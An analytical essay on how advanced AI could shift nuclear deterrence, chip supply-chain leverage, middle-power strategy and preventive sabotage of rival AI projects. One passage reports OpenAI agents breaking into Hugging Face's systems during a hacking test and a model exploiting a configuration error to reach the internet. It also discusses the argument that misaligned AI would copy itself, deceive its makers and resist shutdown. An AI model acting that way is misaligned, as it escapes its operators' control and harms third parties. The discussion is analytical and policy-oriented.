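Surprise is the easiest way for an attacker to improve its odds, and Pimpale considers an attack in peacetime the most feasible kind. But a government that feared one could keep more submarines at sea. With six at sea instead of two, the chance in the table falls from 90% to 74%. The government could also disperse its launchers permanently, though this would lead to more accidents.

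Strategists disagree about whether an attacker needs to destroy all of its enemy's nuclear weapons for a strike to be worthwhile. Many academics think a strike that destroyed 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would be pointless, because the remaining 10% could still devastate the United States. American governments have long favoured *damage limitation*, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If that view is right, AI could strengthen America's bargaining position in a crisis well before it made a fully disarming strike possible.

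Rivals can cancel such gains by building more weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz report that China is expected to expand its arsenal from about 600 warheads to around 1,500 by 2035. A strike that destroyed 90% of the arsenal would leave 60 warheads today and 150 in 2035. The strike would have to destroy 96% of the larger arsenal to leave only 60.

### Limits on superintelligence

These percentages are all guesses, and Fearon thinks even a superintelligent system would struggle to improve on them. A first strike has thousands of steps, and nobody can test it as a whole. Simulations rest on assumptions about hidden forces, so a government couldn't easily tell whether a better computer's forecast was more accurate or misleading.

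Fearon also objects to arguments that give AI whatever ability the story requires. He suggests that AI can't break the laws of physics, predict a choice that a general makes in private by tossing a coin, or calculate the outcome of a complex process without the necessary information. He allows that an AI that could control the minds of generals or leaders might defeat deterrence, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the world's five biggest problems by then.

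Edward Geist of RAND goes further in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which Fearon discusses. He uses results from computer science to argue that combining all the sensor data needed for a disarming strike may be impossible in practice, even with quantum computers. Geist and Alvin Moon later wrote a paper on how physics and computational complexity constrain superintelligent machines more generally. Geist also thinks AI may help deception more than detection, according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*.

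The computational argument is stronger here than in conventional war because a disarming strike needs a nearly perfect answer, not just the good one that is usually enough for an army. But results about computational complexity describe how quickly a general type of problem gets harder as it gets larger. They don't prove that finding a particular country's hundred launchers is too hard. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go as far as Geist. Missing information is a firmer limit than computation, as it is in conventional war. More sensors could weaken that limit, so the cost of building them matters.

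### Could AI make a first strike affordable?

Pimpale argues that cost, more than physics, has protected nuclear deterrence. He compares the cost of an interceptor with the cost of the nuclear missile it is meant to stop, the same cost-exchange ratio that makes cheap drones a problem for expensive interceptors. If an interceptor costs $10 million and a missile costs $1 million, the ratio is 10 and a missile shield is a losing investment. If AI cut the cost of an interceptor to $100,000 while a rival with weaker AI still paid $1 million per missile, the ratio would fall to 0.1.

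He thinks AI could bring about this kind of reversal by the mid-2030s. It would require only AI systems that do most of the work of engineers, accountants and project managers, not superintelligence or better robots. The leading country could then afford large satellite networks, swarms of underwater drones and a space-based shield. More accurate missiles could also carry smaller warheads. He thinks this might reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands, an estimate that assumes no retaliation gets through, and make leaders less reluctant to attack.

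He predicts that AI could cut costs tenfold, but in his example the interceptor's cost falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. A tenfold cut would leave it at $1 million, the same price as the missile. At $100,000, it would be cheaper than the Coyote, which only has to stop slow drones.

His evidence for a tenfold cut in costs comes from the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48% of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22%. The remaining 31 to 51% goes on making and launching the products. If AI made research, development, administration and sales free, total costs would fall only two- to threefold. A tenfold cut would also require production and launch costs to fall by 68 to 80%, and a hundredfold cut would require a fall of 97 to 98%.

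Production costs could fall a long way, because they include some office work and because component prices include other companies' research costs. Pimpale's example is the star tracker, which satellites use to work out which way they are pointing. It can cost over $100,000, although its parts may be worth only a few thousand. Much of the saving would come from spreading design and testing costs over more units, which a big order would achieve even without AI. But fuel, metal, test flights and technicians won't become ten times cheaper just because engineering does.

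The ratio also depends on how many interceptors each missile requires. At a 55% success rate, the shield needs six shots for a 99% chance of a hit. If each missile also releases nine cheap decoys that look like its warhead, the shield needs 60 shots.

| Price of an interceptor | Cost per $1 of missiles: one shot | Six shots | Six shots at each of ten objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $10 | $60 | $600 |
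| $1 million | $1 | $6 | $60 |
| $100,000 | $0.10 | $0.60 | $6 |

AI might improve accuracy and recognise some of the decoys, which would move the result back towards the first column. But interceptors in low orbit circle the Earth, so most are out of reach of any one launch site at a given moment. If one in 50 were within reach, each extra missile at that site would require 50 extra interceptors for a single shot. Even at $100,000 each, those 50 interceptors would cost five times as much as the missile.

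In his longer essay, Pimpale imagines about 100,000 interceptors in space and estimates that a country with a large enough AI lead could prepare a first strike in two to five years. Before launch costs, the interceptors would cost $10 billion at his example price of $100,000 each, $100 billion at $1 million each, or $1 trillion at $10 million each. To put them all in orbit in that time, the country would have to launch an average of 55 to 137 a day. It would also have to build the factories and test the system first. Pimpale accepts that experiments would eventually limit the speed of research, however capable AI became.

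Rivals would notice such a project and keep improving their own AI. If they were seven months behind, as Chinese models have been on average, then seven months later they could use AI as good as what gave the leader its original advantage. Their missiles would become cheaper too. If both countries' costs fell tenfold, the ratio would return to 10. Pimpale's scenario therefore requires a much larger lead than today's, or a rival that is very slow to use AI in its weapons factories.

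His argument is stronger for surveillance than for missile defence. A satellite network that made mobile launchers easier to find would need far fewer spacecraft than a missile shield and wouldn't have to intercept missiles. He is uncertain which country would lead by the 2030s, and thinks a longer race would favour China because of its industrial capacity.

### A breakthrough too fast to answer

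Winter-Levy and Lalwani think deterrence will probably hold because defenders have many possible countermeasures and attackers would need to be nearly certain of success. They are less confident if AI goes from human level to far beyond it within weeks or months. Deterrence would then depend on whether AI could threaten an arsenal faster than its owner could adapt.

Rivals could see thousands of new satellites or ocean sensors, but they might not know that another country had developed far better software for analysing the data that country already had. Such software probably threatens mobile launchers more than submarines, because satellites already photograph roads while much of the ocean has no sensors. Russia and China would therefore have more to fear than the United States, Britain and France, which have no mobile launchers on land. But Russia and China also have missile submarines,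 so losing their mobile launchers would not disarm them.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, warns that the first state to control superintelligence could gain a "strategic monopoly" on power. A rival that fears such a monopoly could be tempted to attack before the leading state achieves it.

To overcome nuclear deterrence, the leading state would have to discover a way to disarm its rivals, build whatever the method required before they responded, and trust the method enough to risk its own cities. It would then have to use its military superiority to make other states obey. The United States couldn't do that when it alone had nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy adds that the United States had overwhelming technological superiority in Vietnam and Afghanistan and lost both wars.

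A state might not have to attack, though. Pimpale suggests that it could display its new forces and let a weaker rival conclude that resistance was hopeless. Success would depend on the rival's beliefs as much as on the weapons, and a government fighting for survival might dare the stronger state to attack. In Fearon's auction, the stronger state would still have to accept some risk of losing a city, for a goal it probably valued less than its rival valued survival.

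### What deterrence leaves open

Nuclear threats are credible only when the stakes are very high. No government would risk its cities because a foreign company had taken over the market for cars or cloud computing. The same is true of most disputes over technical standards, loans and diplomatic influence. A country with much better AI could take a large share of world trade and win over many of its rivals' partners without coming close to provoking a nuclear attack.

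A country with a military lead from AI could also win wars in other countries. Goldstein and Salib point out that American nuclear weapons didn't stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion didn't threaten the existence of the United States. In proxy wars, the side with stronger conventional forces can generally expect to win. If AI made one country's forces much stronger, that country might start such wars more often while still avoiding attacks on nuclear-armed states.

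Nuclear weapons protect a country's minor territory less well than its capital. Fearon thinks better targeting or autonomous weapons could help a state seize land that its rival wants but doesn't regard as vital. Goldstein and Salib doubt that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. Taiwan is a more dangerous case because China and the United States might both see their interests there as vital and misjudge how much risk the other would accept.

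States without nuclear weapons have the least protection. Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and Fearon expects AI to give similar advantages to the first states that use it well in battle. The United States has promised to protect some non-nuclear states, such as Japan and Germany. The value of that promise depends on whether Washington would risk its own cities for theirs, and an adversary with a large AI lead would make the promise riskier to keep.

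Goldstein and Salib conclude that if the United States lost the race to AGI while deterrence held, it would lose its power to police the world but could still defend its own territory. A country with neither nuclear weapons nor a reliable ally could lose its territory as well, which would give it a strong reason to build a bomb.

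## How allies, suppliers and companies share the advantage

The United States has the best AI models, but they belong to private companies rather than the government. These companies train them on chips that a Taiwanese company makes with machines from a Dutch company. Any of these companies, or the governments that regulate them, can delay or withhold some of the benefits an American lead in AI might bring. The lead is also worth less if nobody can reliably control the AI.

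### The supply chain for advanced chips

Making an advanced AI chip takes companies from at least five countries. American companies such as Nvidia design the chip, and TSMC makes it in Taiwan. Printing the chip's finest patterns requires machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. *Why the Netherlands Must Hold the Line on ASML*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the chip. Japanese companies dominate the supply of photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings on which the patterns are printed.

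In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman introduced the term *weaponised interdependence* for using such positions to pressure others. TRENDS's *The Compute Hierarchy* applies the term to AI. A supplier's leverage depends on how much harm a cutoff would do and how long the customer would take to replace the supplier. The replacement times below are rough judgements for a superpower that gets no help from the supplier.

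| Country | Main contribution | Likely time to replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | EUV machines | Ten years or more |
| Taiwan | Manufacture of most of the best AI chips | Three to five years for one factory, longer for TSMC's whole output |
| South Korea | Most high-bandwidth memory | Two to four years, since the American company Micron also makes it |
| Japan | Photoresists and other materials | One to five years, depending on the material |

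ASML needed about two decades to take EUV from early research to mass production. TSMC took about three and a half years to bring its first Arizona factory from the start of construction to volume production, even with its own engineers in charge. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), a study of how states would behave in a race to superintelligence, predicts that superpowers will develop domestic supply chains in "a handful of years". That timeline seems reasonable for memory and most materials, but developing EUV machines that quickly would probably require stolen designs or AI that did much of the engineering.

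A cutoff would leave a country with the chips it already had but stop the total from growing. If the computing power available to run AI grows 2.5-fold a year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate, a country that got no new chips for two years would have about a sixth of the computing power it would otherwise have had (1 ÷ 2.5²). That would matter a great deal in a long race but much less in one a country could win within months.

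### The dispute over ASML

The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress, shows how hard it is to say who holds this leverage. It would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American controls on chipmaking machines for China, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). If they refused, Washington would impose the restrictions itself, under a rule that covers foreign products containing or using American technology. The bill targets deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which are less advanced than EUV machines, none of which ASML has shipped to China.

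The bill would ban both sales and servicing, and the servicing ban would affect Chinese chipmaking sooner. Two Chinese memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. Without ASML's maintenance, Chinese factories would produce a falling share of usable chips within 12 to 18 months. That is still longer than China's average lag in AI models, which is seven months.

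ASML would bear much of the cost. It earned a third of its €32.7 billion revenue in China in 2025, and its finance chief says a full servicing ban could cut total revenue by 14 to 15%. *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle* (Bakolia, 2026) reports that the company expects China's share of revenue to fall to about 20% in 2026. China is therefore losing some of its power to punish ASML by buying less, though RUSI warns that Beijing could retaliate against the Netherlands in other ways.

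In November 2026 the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that his country "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). He is working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the US bill to curb ASML's sales, and may consider countermeasures if it passes, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The Netherlands has leverage because the United States couldn't replace ASML in 150 days or even in several years. The United States also has leverage, because ASML needs American parts and customers.

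A supplier that uses its leverage also gives its customers a reason to find or develop alternatives. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, argues that further curbs would speed up China's development of its own machines. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but there is a precedent from 2019, when Japan tightened controls on exports of three chipmaking materials to South Korea. Within about two years, South Korean companies had replaced most of their Japanese hydrogen fluoride, a chemical for etching and cleaning chips. They made much less progress in replacing photoresists, which are harder to copy.

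### Whether AI makes allies more valuable

*How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an economic reason to expect allies to gain from American AI. Companies that sell general-purpose technologies often keep only a small part of the benefit, especially if they undercut one another with similar products. Since most factories and skilled workers are outside the United States, most of the economic gain should arise abroad, and much of it should stay there.

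How the gains from AI are shared depends heavily on competition between AI companies. Suppose AI raises the yearly output of a German factory from $100 million to $130 million. If competing companies charge the factory $5 million a year for their models, it keeps $25 million of the gain. If one company has the only good model, it might charge $28 million and leave the factory $2 million.

A country with abundant AI labour might instead make for itself what it now buys from allies. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, an interview summary on the same forum, recommends that allies modernise their factories to work closely with the best models. Otherwise, it warns, the United States will rebuild the capacity at home and their leverage "evaporates". A rough way to judge when this would be worthwhile is

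payback time = cost of rebuilding the industry at home ÷ yearly benefit of no longer depending on the ally

If rebuilding costs $200 billion and the benefit is $10 billion a year, the payback time is 20 years, and few governments would bother. If AI and robots cut the cost to $40 billion, the payback time falls to four years.

Automated forces could reduce the need for allied soldiers, but they would still need allied territory, because cheap drones have short ranges and somebody has to store, launch and repair them near the fighting. Bases in Japan could become more valuable to the United States even if Japanese troops became less valuable.

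AI would have to cause an enormous boom to replace the economic weight of America's allies. At market exchange rates, the American economy is about 1.6 times the size of China's, and adding five large allies raises that to about 2.6 times. To reach 2.6 alone, the United States would have to expand its economy by more than 60% while China gained nothing. Even Aldasoro and colleagues' high estimate of AI's effect is a 45% gain over ten years.

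Several kinds of evidence would help show whether AI is making allies more or less valuable to the United States. If they are becoming more valuable, the price of AI services should fall towards the cost of providing them, and foreign firms that use those services should become more profitable. Washington would probably also give allies early access to new models in exchange for their machines and materials. If allies are becoming less valuable, each new American chip factory should take less time and money to build than the last, and American imports of specialised machines should shrink. The US government would probably also become more willing to give up foreign bases.

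The MATCH Act is ambiguous evidence. It treats an ally harshly, but governments have little reason to threaten suppliers they don't need. Both predictions could also come true, one after the other. Automated research will probably arrive years before automated chip factories, and allies' bargaining power may be greatest between the two. If so, they would do best to make long-term deals early. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht thinks many allies are missing this chance because they underestimate how fast AI is advancing. He fears that their mistakes could leave them dependent on America's adversaries or give them a reason to obstruct AI progress everywhere.

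### The bleakest forecast for middle powers

"Middle power" has no agreed definition, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out. In discussions of AI it usually means a country that can't compete with the United States and China for the best models but hopes to influence how the technology develops.

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that middle powers have poor prospects. As in the strongest version of the dominance doctrine, the leader's advantage can only grow once AI does most AI research. Unless states agree to prevent it, the race ends with one superpower dominating the world, a war between superpowers or AI escaping human control. Middle powers can't win this race, and those that supply chips or machines can only delay it. A few have nuclear weapons, but according to the study, these probably wouldn't stop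 a superpower's AI programme, because it would be unclear which step in AI research would trigger an attack and a nuclear threat can't be carried out in small steps.

The study calls the remaining strategy the "Vassal's Wager", which means allying with one superpower and hoping that it wins. The superpower would have to build superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a devastating war. It would then have to respect its ally's sovereignty, which the ally could no longer force it to do. If each of these four outcomes independently had a 70% chance, the chance of all four would be only about 24%.

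This forecast follows from the study's premise that access to the best AI determines nearly everything else. The winning superpower will still need partners, and middle powers will keep some choices, if AI progress levels off, if rivals copy the technology quickly or if nuclear deterrence holds. The study discusses a plateau in less detail, but it expects middle powers to lose diplomatic leverage in that case too if American or Chinese companies automate much of their economies.

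### What middle powers can do

Without superintelligence, the choice is less stark but still unpleasant. The Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* calls it a choice between dependency and weakness. A country that adopts American or Chinese systems risks data theft, bad terms and sudden restrictions on service, while one that avoids them may fall behind in productivity, science and military strength.

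Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) examines several ways to reduce this risk. A country can commit fully to one superpower in return for guaranteed access and security, or specialise in something that others need, as the Netherlands has done. The Gulf states can offer cheap energy, and Chatham House thinks energy could plausibly be the main bottleneck for AI by 2030. Abu Dhabi is already the site of a large data centre for Stargate, an initiative led by OpenAI and its partners. Hosting it gives the Emirates something to bargain with, but the United States decides whether the chips for it can go there.

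India has more room to avoid choosing between the United States and China. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) groups it with South Korea and Singapore as "swing states" that delay commitments, side with different powers on different issues and help rival camps agree on rules. Even a much smaller economy such as Kazakhstan can hedge. According to RUSI, in 2026 it joined both Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, and WAICO, its Chinese counterpart for AI cooperation. Hedging works only while both superpowers care more about having partners than about exclusive loyalty.

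EU members can combine their purchasing power. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* proposes that middle powers make binding commitments to buy one another's products, which would give young companies steady revenue and data from real use. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, considers national independence in AI unattainable and likewise prefers small groups of countries with complementary strengths.

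The most ambitious option is to build a frontier model together. Leicht puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years, plus another $100 billion for every six months of delay. Without delays, that is $125 billion a year, or about 0.6% of the combined output of Germany, Japan, Britain, France and Italy. These countries could afford it, but Britain, Japan and South Korea may prefer their own deals with Washington. The project would probably also need American-designed chips, and Washington could block their sale. Segal reports that middle powers hope spreading AI through their economies will matter as much as inventing it. This would be much cheaper, as long as someone keeps selling or giving them good models.

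### Governments and their AI companies

*AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible futures, each with a different leader in AI development: American companies, the US government, Chinese organisations or an international public-private consortium. The United States in 2026 most closely resembles the first. Its companies decide what to train, when to release it and, within export controls and other laws, who may use it. A company's lead becomes a national one only to the extent that the government can buy, borrow or take over its systems, and the company may prefer to sell the same model to firms in dozens of countries.

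The US government has considerable power over exports and is an important customer of AI companies, but it relies mostly on the companies' promises to manage their risks. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists four commitments. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous behaviour, assign an internal team to check the controls, hire an external auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the work.

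The accord is voluntary and says only that turning these steps into law may make sense "over time". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common testing method and creates no government-appointed auditor. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. On 3 December officials met the six companies and set dates for the accord, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, and to have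 minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. These deadlines are not legally binding, but Congress is considering a bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would cover much of what the accord covers.

China's government has more ways to direct companies. Companies must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before they offer chatbots to the public. The Communist Party has committees inside large companies, and state funds invest in chips and AI. The government has shown that it will damage successful companies to keep them obedient. It stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling shares to the public in 2020 and fined Alibaba about $2.8 billion the next year. Pavel and colleagues add that China's policy of *military-civil fusion* encourages companies, universities and government bodies to share resources.

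These powers help Beijing direct AI towards factories or weapons, but they can't produce the advanced chips that Chinese companies lack. Harsh treatment may also discourage the entrepreneurs China needs. Because Chinese companies release many of their best models openly, Beijing can't reserve those models for its own use. For now the US government has access to better AI, while China's government has more authority over its country's AI companies.

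The United States could gain similar authority by taking over its AI companies. Rendall and colleagues note that a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI in 2024. A takeover would make it easier to protect the models and direct them to military work, but it could drive away staff, investors and foreign customers who now support the American lead.

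### Control of the AI itself

Even a government with full control of its AI companies might not control their AI. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September another OpenAI model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October and OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

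The September pause lasted less than a month, so it used up only a small part of a seven-month lead. The incidents also fell far short of a permanent escape. But a government that wanted to use such systems against a rival would have to expect some of them to attack targets nobody had chosen. These could include targets in allied countries or targets a rival considered vital.

Rendall and his co-authors think the danger grows with the AI's ability. A state with a decisive lead might place itself above all others, but a superintelligence that escaped control "might itself become the hierarch". Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and freedom, so an AI system with the wrong goals would have reason to copy itself, deceive its makers and stop them from switching it off. It could do great harm without being hostile to people. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40% thought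 there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rendall and his co-authors accept that the odds are highly uncertain but think a loss this large deserves attention even if it is unlikely.

Believers in the dominance doctrine and in what Amadori and colleagues call the "extinction doctrine" mostly expect superintelligence to come soon and be overwhelmingly powerful. The main difference is that the first group expects the winner to keep control of it, while the second expects everyone, including the winner, to lose control.

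Racing could therefore reduce a country's chance of benefiting from AI even if it made the country more likely to finish first. Suppose a careful country has a 50% chance of finishing first and a 90% chance of controlling what it builds. Its chance of doing both is 45%. If it hurries, its chance of finishing first might rise to 70% while its chance of keeping control falls to 60%, which lowers its chance of doing both to 42%. Hurrying would also make an uncontrolled superintelligence much more likely.

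Aschenbrenner draws the opposite conclusion, that the United States should race to build a comfortable lead so that it could use part of it to make its AI safe before continuing. Rendall and his colleagues object that this works only if the government is willing to give up some of its lead, and they see little sign that the Trump administration is. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help someone seize power inside the United States.

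The value of the spare time Aschenbrenner describes also depends on what the rival does. Suppose a country with a seven-month lead spends six months making its AI reliable. Its lead shrinks to one month if the rival takes no precautions, but stays at seven months if the rival takes the same ones.

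## How rivals respond before the balance shifts

A country that expects to fall far behind may attack while it still has a good chance of winning. Political scientists call this *preventive war*. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives two examples of its being considered in the nuclear age. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the US government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Both ideas came from fear of how powerful a rival would become, but neither was carried out.

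### When waiting is worse than fighting

War destroys things that both sides value, so rational states should prefer a deal. If one state would have an 80% chance of winning, both would do better by splitting what is in dispute 80–20 than by fighting over it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gave two main reasons why they might fight anyway. States may misjudge each other because each hides or exaggerates its strength and resolve. They may also be unable to commit to a deal. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that both problems could cause a war before anyone builds superintelligence, and that the commitment problem is more serious.

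A rising state would like to promise that it won't exploit its future strength, but nobody could hold it to that promise once it was strong. In Fearon's model, the declining state therefore attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ is the rising state's chance of winning a war now, and p₂ is its chance after power has shifted. The declining state's cost of war is c, where 1 is the value of one year's control of everything in dispute. Both states give next year δ times the weight of this year.

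The condition for war holds when fighting now is worth more to the declining state than the best peaceful offer. Fighting now is worth (1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − δ) − c. The best peaceful offer gives the state everything this year, worth 1, and from next year only what it could get by fighting then, which adds δ × [(1 − p₂) ÷ (1 − δ) − c].

Suppose p₁ is 0.5 and δ is 0.9. Having everything in dispute forever is then worth 10.

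| Shift in power | p₂ | c | δp₂ − p₁ | c(1 − δ)² | Value of fighting now | Value of the best peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.55 | 2 | −0.005 | 0.02 | 3 | 3.25 | Peace |
| Large | 0.95 | 2 | 0.355 | 0.02 | 3 | 1 | War |
| Large, with nuclear weapons | 0.95 | 50 | 0.355 | 0.5 | −45 | 1 | Peace |

Nuclear war, with a stand-in cost of 50, would destroy five times as much value as the states are fighting over. But even the prospect of a much less destructive war could deter an attack. The table assumes that the declining state can't end up with less than nothing, so any cost above 4 keeps the peace. Without that assumption, the formula lets the rising state later demand more than everything at stake, and the large shift causes war at any cost below 35.5.

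The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If the rising state's chance of winning went from 0.5 to 0.95 in six equal yearly steps, peace would hold even at a cost of 2, because the rising state could offer its rival enough each year to make waiting worthwhile. If the same rise took five steps, war would break out in the first year. These numbers are only illustrative, but this is why an AI breakthrough could be more dangerous than decades of faster economic growth that led to the same balance of power.

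### OpenAI's gradual and abrupt cases

The OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison without the formula. Its scenario has one nation that leads in AI and another that is permanently behind. The leader can race ahead or agree to keep the two roughly level. The follower can wait or try to cripple the leader's AI.

If AI improves gradually as countries put more resources into it, the follower would lose by attacking and could accept the result of waiting. If AI improves abruptly and soon gives the leader a decisive advantage, the follower has a much stronger reason to attack. Pruet and his co-authors add an intermediate case they call "spiky" AI, in which systems become extraordinary in a few areas such as hacking. Such a lead might greatly improve a country's chances in a cyber conflict while leaving its rival's nuclear weapons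 intact.

Steady progress in AI can still shift military power abruptly. Pruet and his colleagues give the example of a trap that looks attractive until a planner thinks far enough ahead. Suppose the harm appears only at the twelfth move. An AI system that improves from planning six moves ahead to planning 11 still falls into the trap, but planning one more move ahead is enough to avoid it.

For the paper, OpenAI interviewed 18 people, most of them current or former American officials and heads of national laboratories. None was confident they could predict how AI would affect security. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, said that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers. Another interviewee thought officials had enough information but lacked a "visceral" belief in it.

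Many of the interviewees regarded adoption as decisive. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, compared armed forces that can't absorb AI to a person at a feast with their jaw wired shut. Slow adoption makes the gradual case more likely, since an air force would need time to benefit from even a sudden advance in AI. But a rival that expects rapid adoption might still attack. The interviews provide little evidence of how Beijing would judge an American lead, because nobody on OpenAI's list speaks for the Chinese government.

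A follower may not know which case it is in. Satellites can photograph a data centre but can't reveal what the AI inside it has discovered. Pat Fitch, a deputy director at Los Alamos National Laboratory, thinks a competitor that quietly turns AI into real products could come to dominate the world economy. Pruet and his colleagues suggest that governments track how much AI output each country can produce and how quickly it could divert its chips to an emergency. These figures would reduce false alarms, but a follower could also learn from them that it really was running out of time.

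### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of attack could keep the peace. They propose *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, any state that tries to dominate the others through superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. Rivals would have reason to do so because the state could dominate them if it kept control of its AI, and if it lost control, the AI might destroy them too.

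They describe a ladder of increasingly serious attacks:

1. Spies read AI developers' messages and break into their phones.
2. Hackers or blackmailed employees secretly spoil the training data or make chips fail more often. Training is unpredictable anyway, so the developers might blame bad luck.
3. Open cyberattacks disable a data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles destroy data centres or their power stations.
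5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The model for covert sabotage is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. Hendrycks and his co-authors believe missile attacks are probably unnecessary.

Hendrycks and his colleagues estimate that burying a country's data centres would make construction take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees could still get in, and rivals could attack before the site was finished. Hendrycks and his colleagues want states to agree not to build such defences. They cite the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as a precedent, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other.

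They also want states to build large data centres far from cities and to tell each other which actions would provoke which response. Inspections would distinguish ordinary AI services from dangerous projects. An AI inspector might examine secret code on site and report only whether the project broke the rules. They expect the standoff to give states time to make these arrangements, and don't intend it to last for decades.

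*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the AI superpowers are already in a state of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which the threat of sabotage deters each from seeking dominance through AI, and that governments only have to recognise it. The claim is doubtful because China has so far tolerated an American lead, and nobody has shown that either country could reliably stop the other's most advanced project.

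### Whether sabotage would work

Sabotage is far cheaper than war, which makes the threat more believable but also makes a preventive attack more tempting. Roughly, it pays if

chance it works × loss it prevents > cost of sabotage + chance of nuclear war × cost of nuclear war

Suppose, in the units of Fearon's model, that the follower will lose its half of everything in dispute, worth 5, unless sabotage works. Suppose also that it loses 0.5 by attempting sabotage and would lose 50 in a nuclear war. If sabotage has an even chance of working, it is worthwhile only if the chance that it leads to nuclear war is below 4%. Even if sabotage were certain to work, that risk could be no more than 9%.

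The proposal quickly attracted critics. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney replied with *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, wrote in *Refining MAIM* about the changes the plan would need to meet the conditions for deterrence. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr published another critique, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI Advantage*. Rendall and colleagues, who cite these replies when discussing preventive attacks, think it is unclear whether cyberattacks would stop an AI programme. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over a seemingly harmless activity.

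Deterrence requires a line that both sides can recognise, and AI development has no obvious one, because the same data centre can train a chatbot or automate AI research. Hendrycks and his co-authors admit that setting thresholds and watching rival projects are "wicked problems", meaning that no technical fix can settle them. Rivals also have little time to respond. If AI research sped up tenfold, a rival that took three months to notice and respond would have allowed the equivalent of 30 months of progress at the old pace.

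Sabotage might also delay the leader only briefly. Destroying a data centre doesn't destroy copies of the model kept elsewhere, or the knowledge of the people who built it. The follower would also have to break into the leader's systems with weaker AI than the leader uses to defend them.

*Superintelligence Strategy* anticipates some of these objections. A state considering a bid for dominance can't be sure that every rival will hold back, and any one rival that finds the risk unacceptable could start the sabotage. Rivals can also threaten targets other than AI, so protecting its data centres wouldn't be enough to make the leader safe. These replies are reasonable, but the wider threats would raise the risk of nuclear war, and that risk makes states hesitate to carry them out.

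Rendall and his colleagues don't rule out an attack. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States risked nuclear war over missiles that had not been fired, and a government might take the same risk if it saw clear evidence of an intelligence explosion in a rival country. They also worry that an AI race could turn a crisis over Taiwan and its chip factories into a war.

### What leaders believe

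Karl Mueller, a critic of MAIM, argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that whether a state attacks depends on what its leaders expect AI to do, even if they are wrong. For example, a government might strike first because it mistakenly believes AI will soon be able to disarm a nuclear power.

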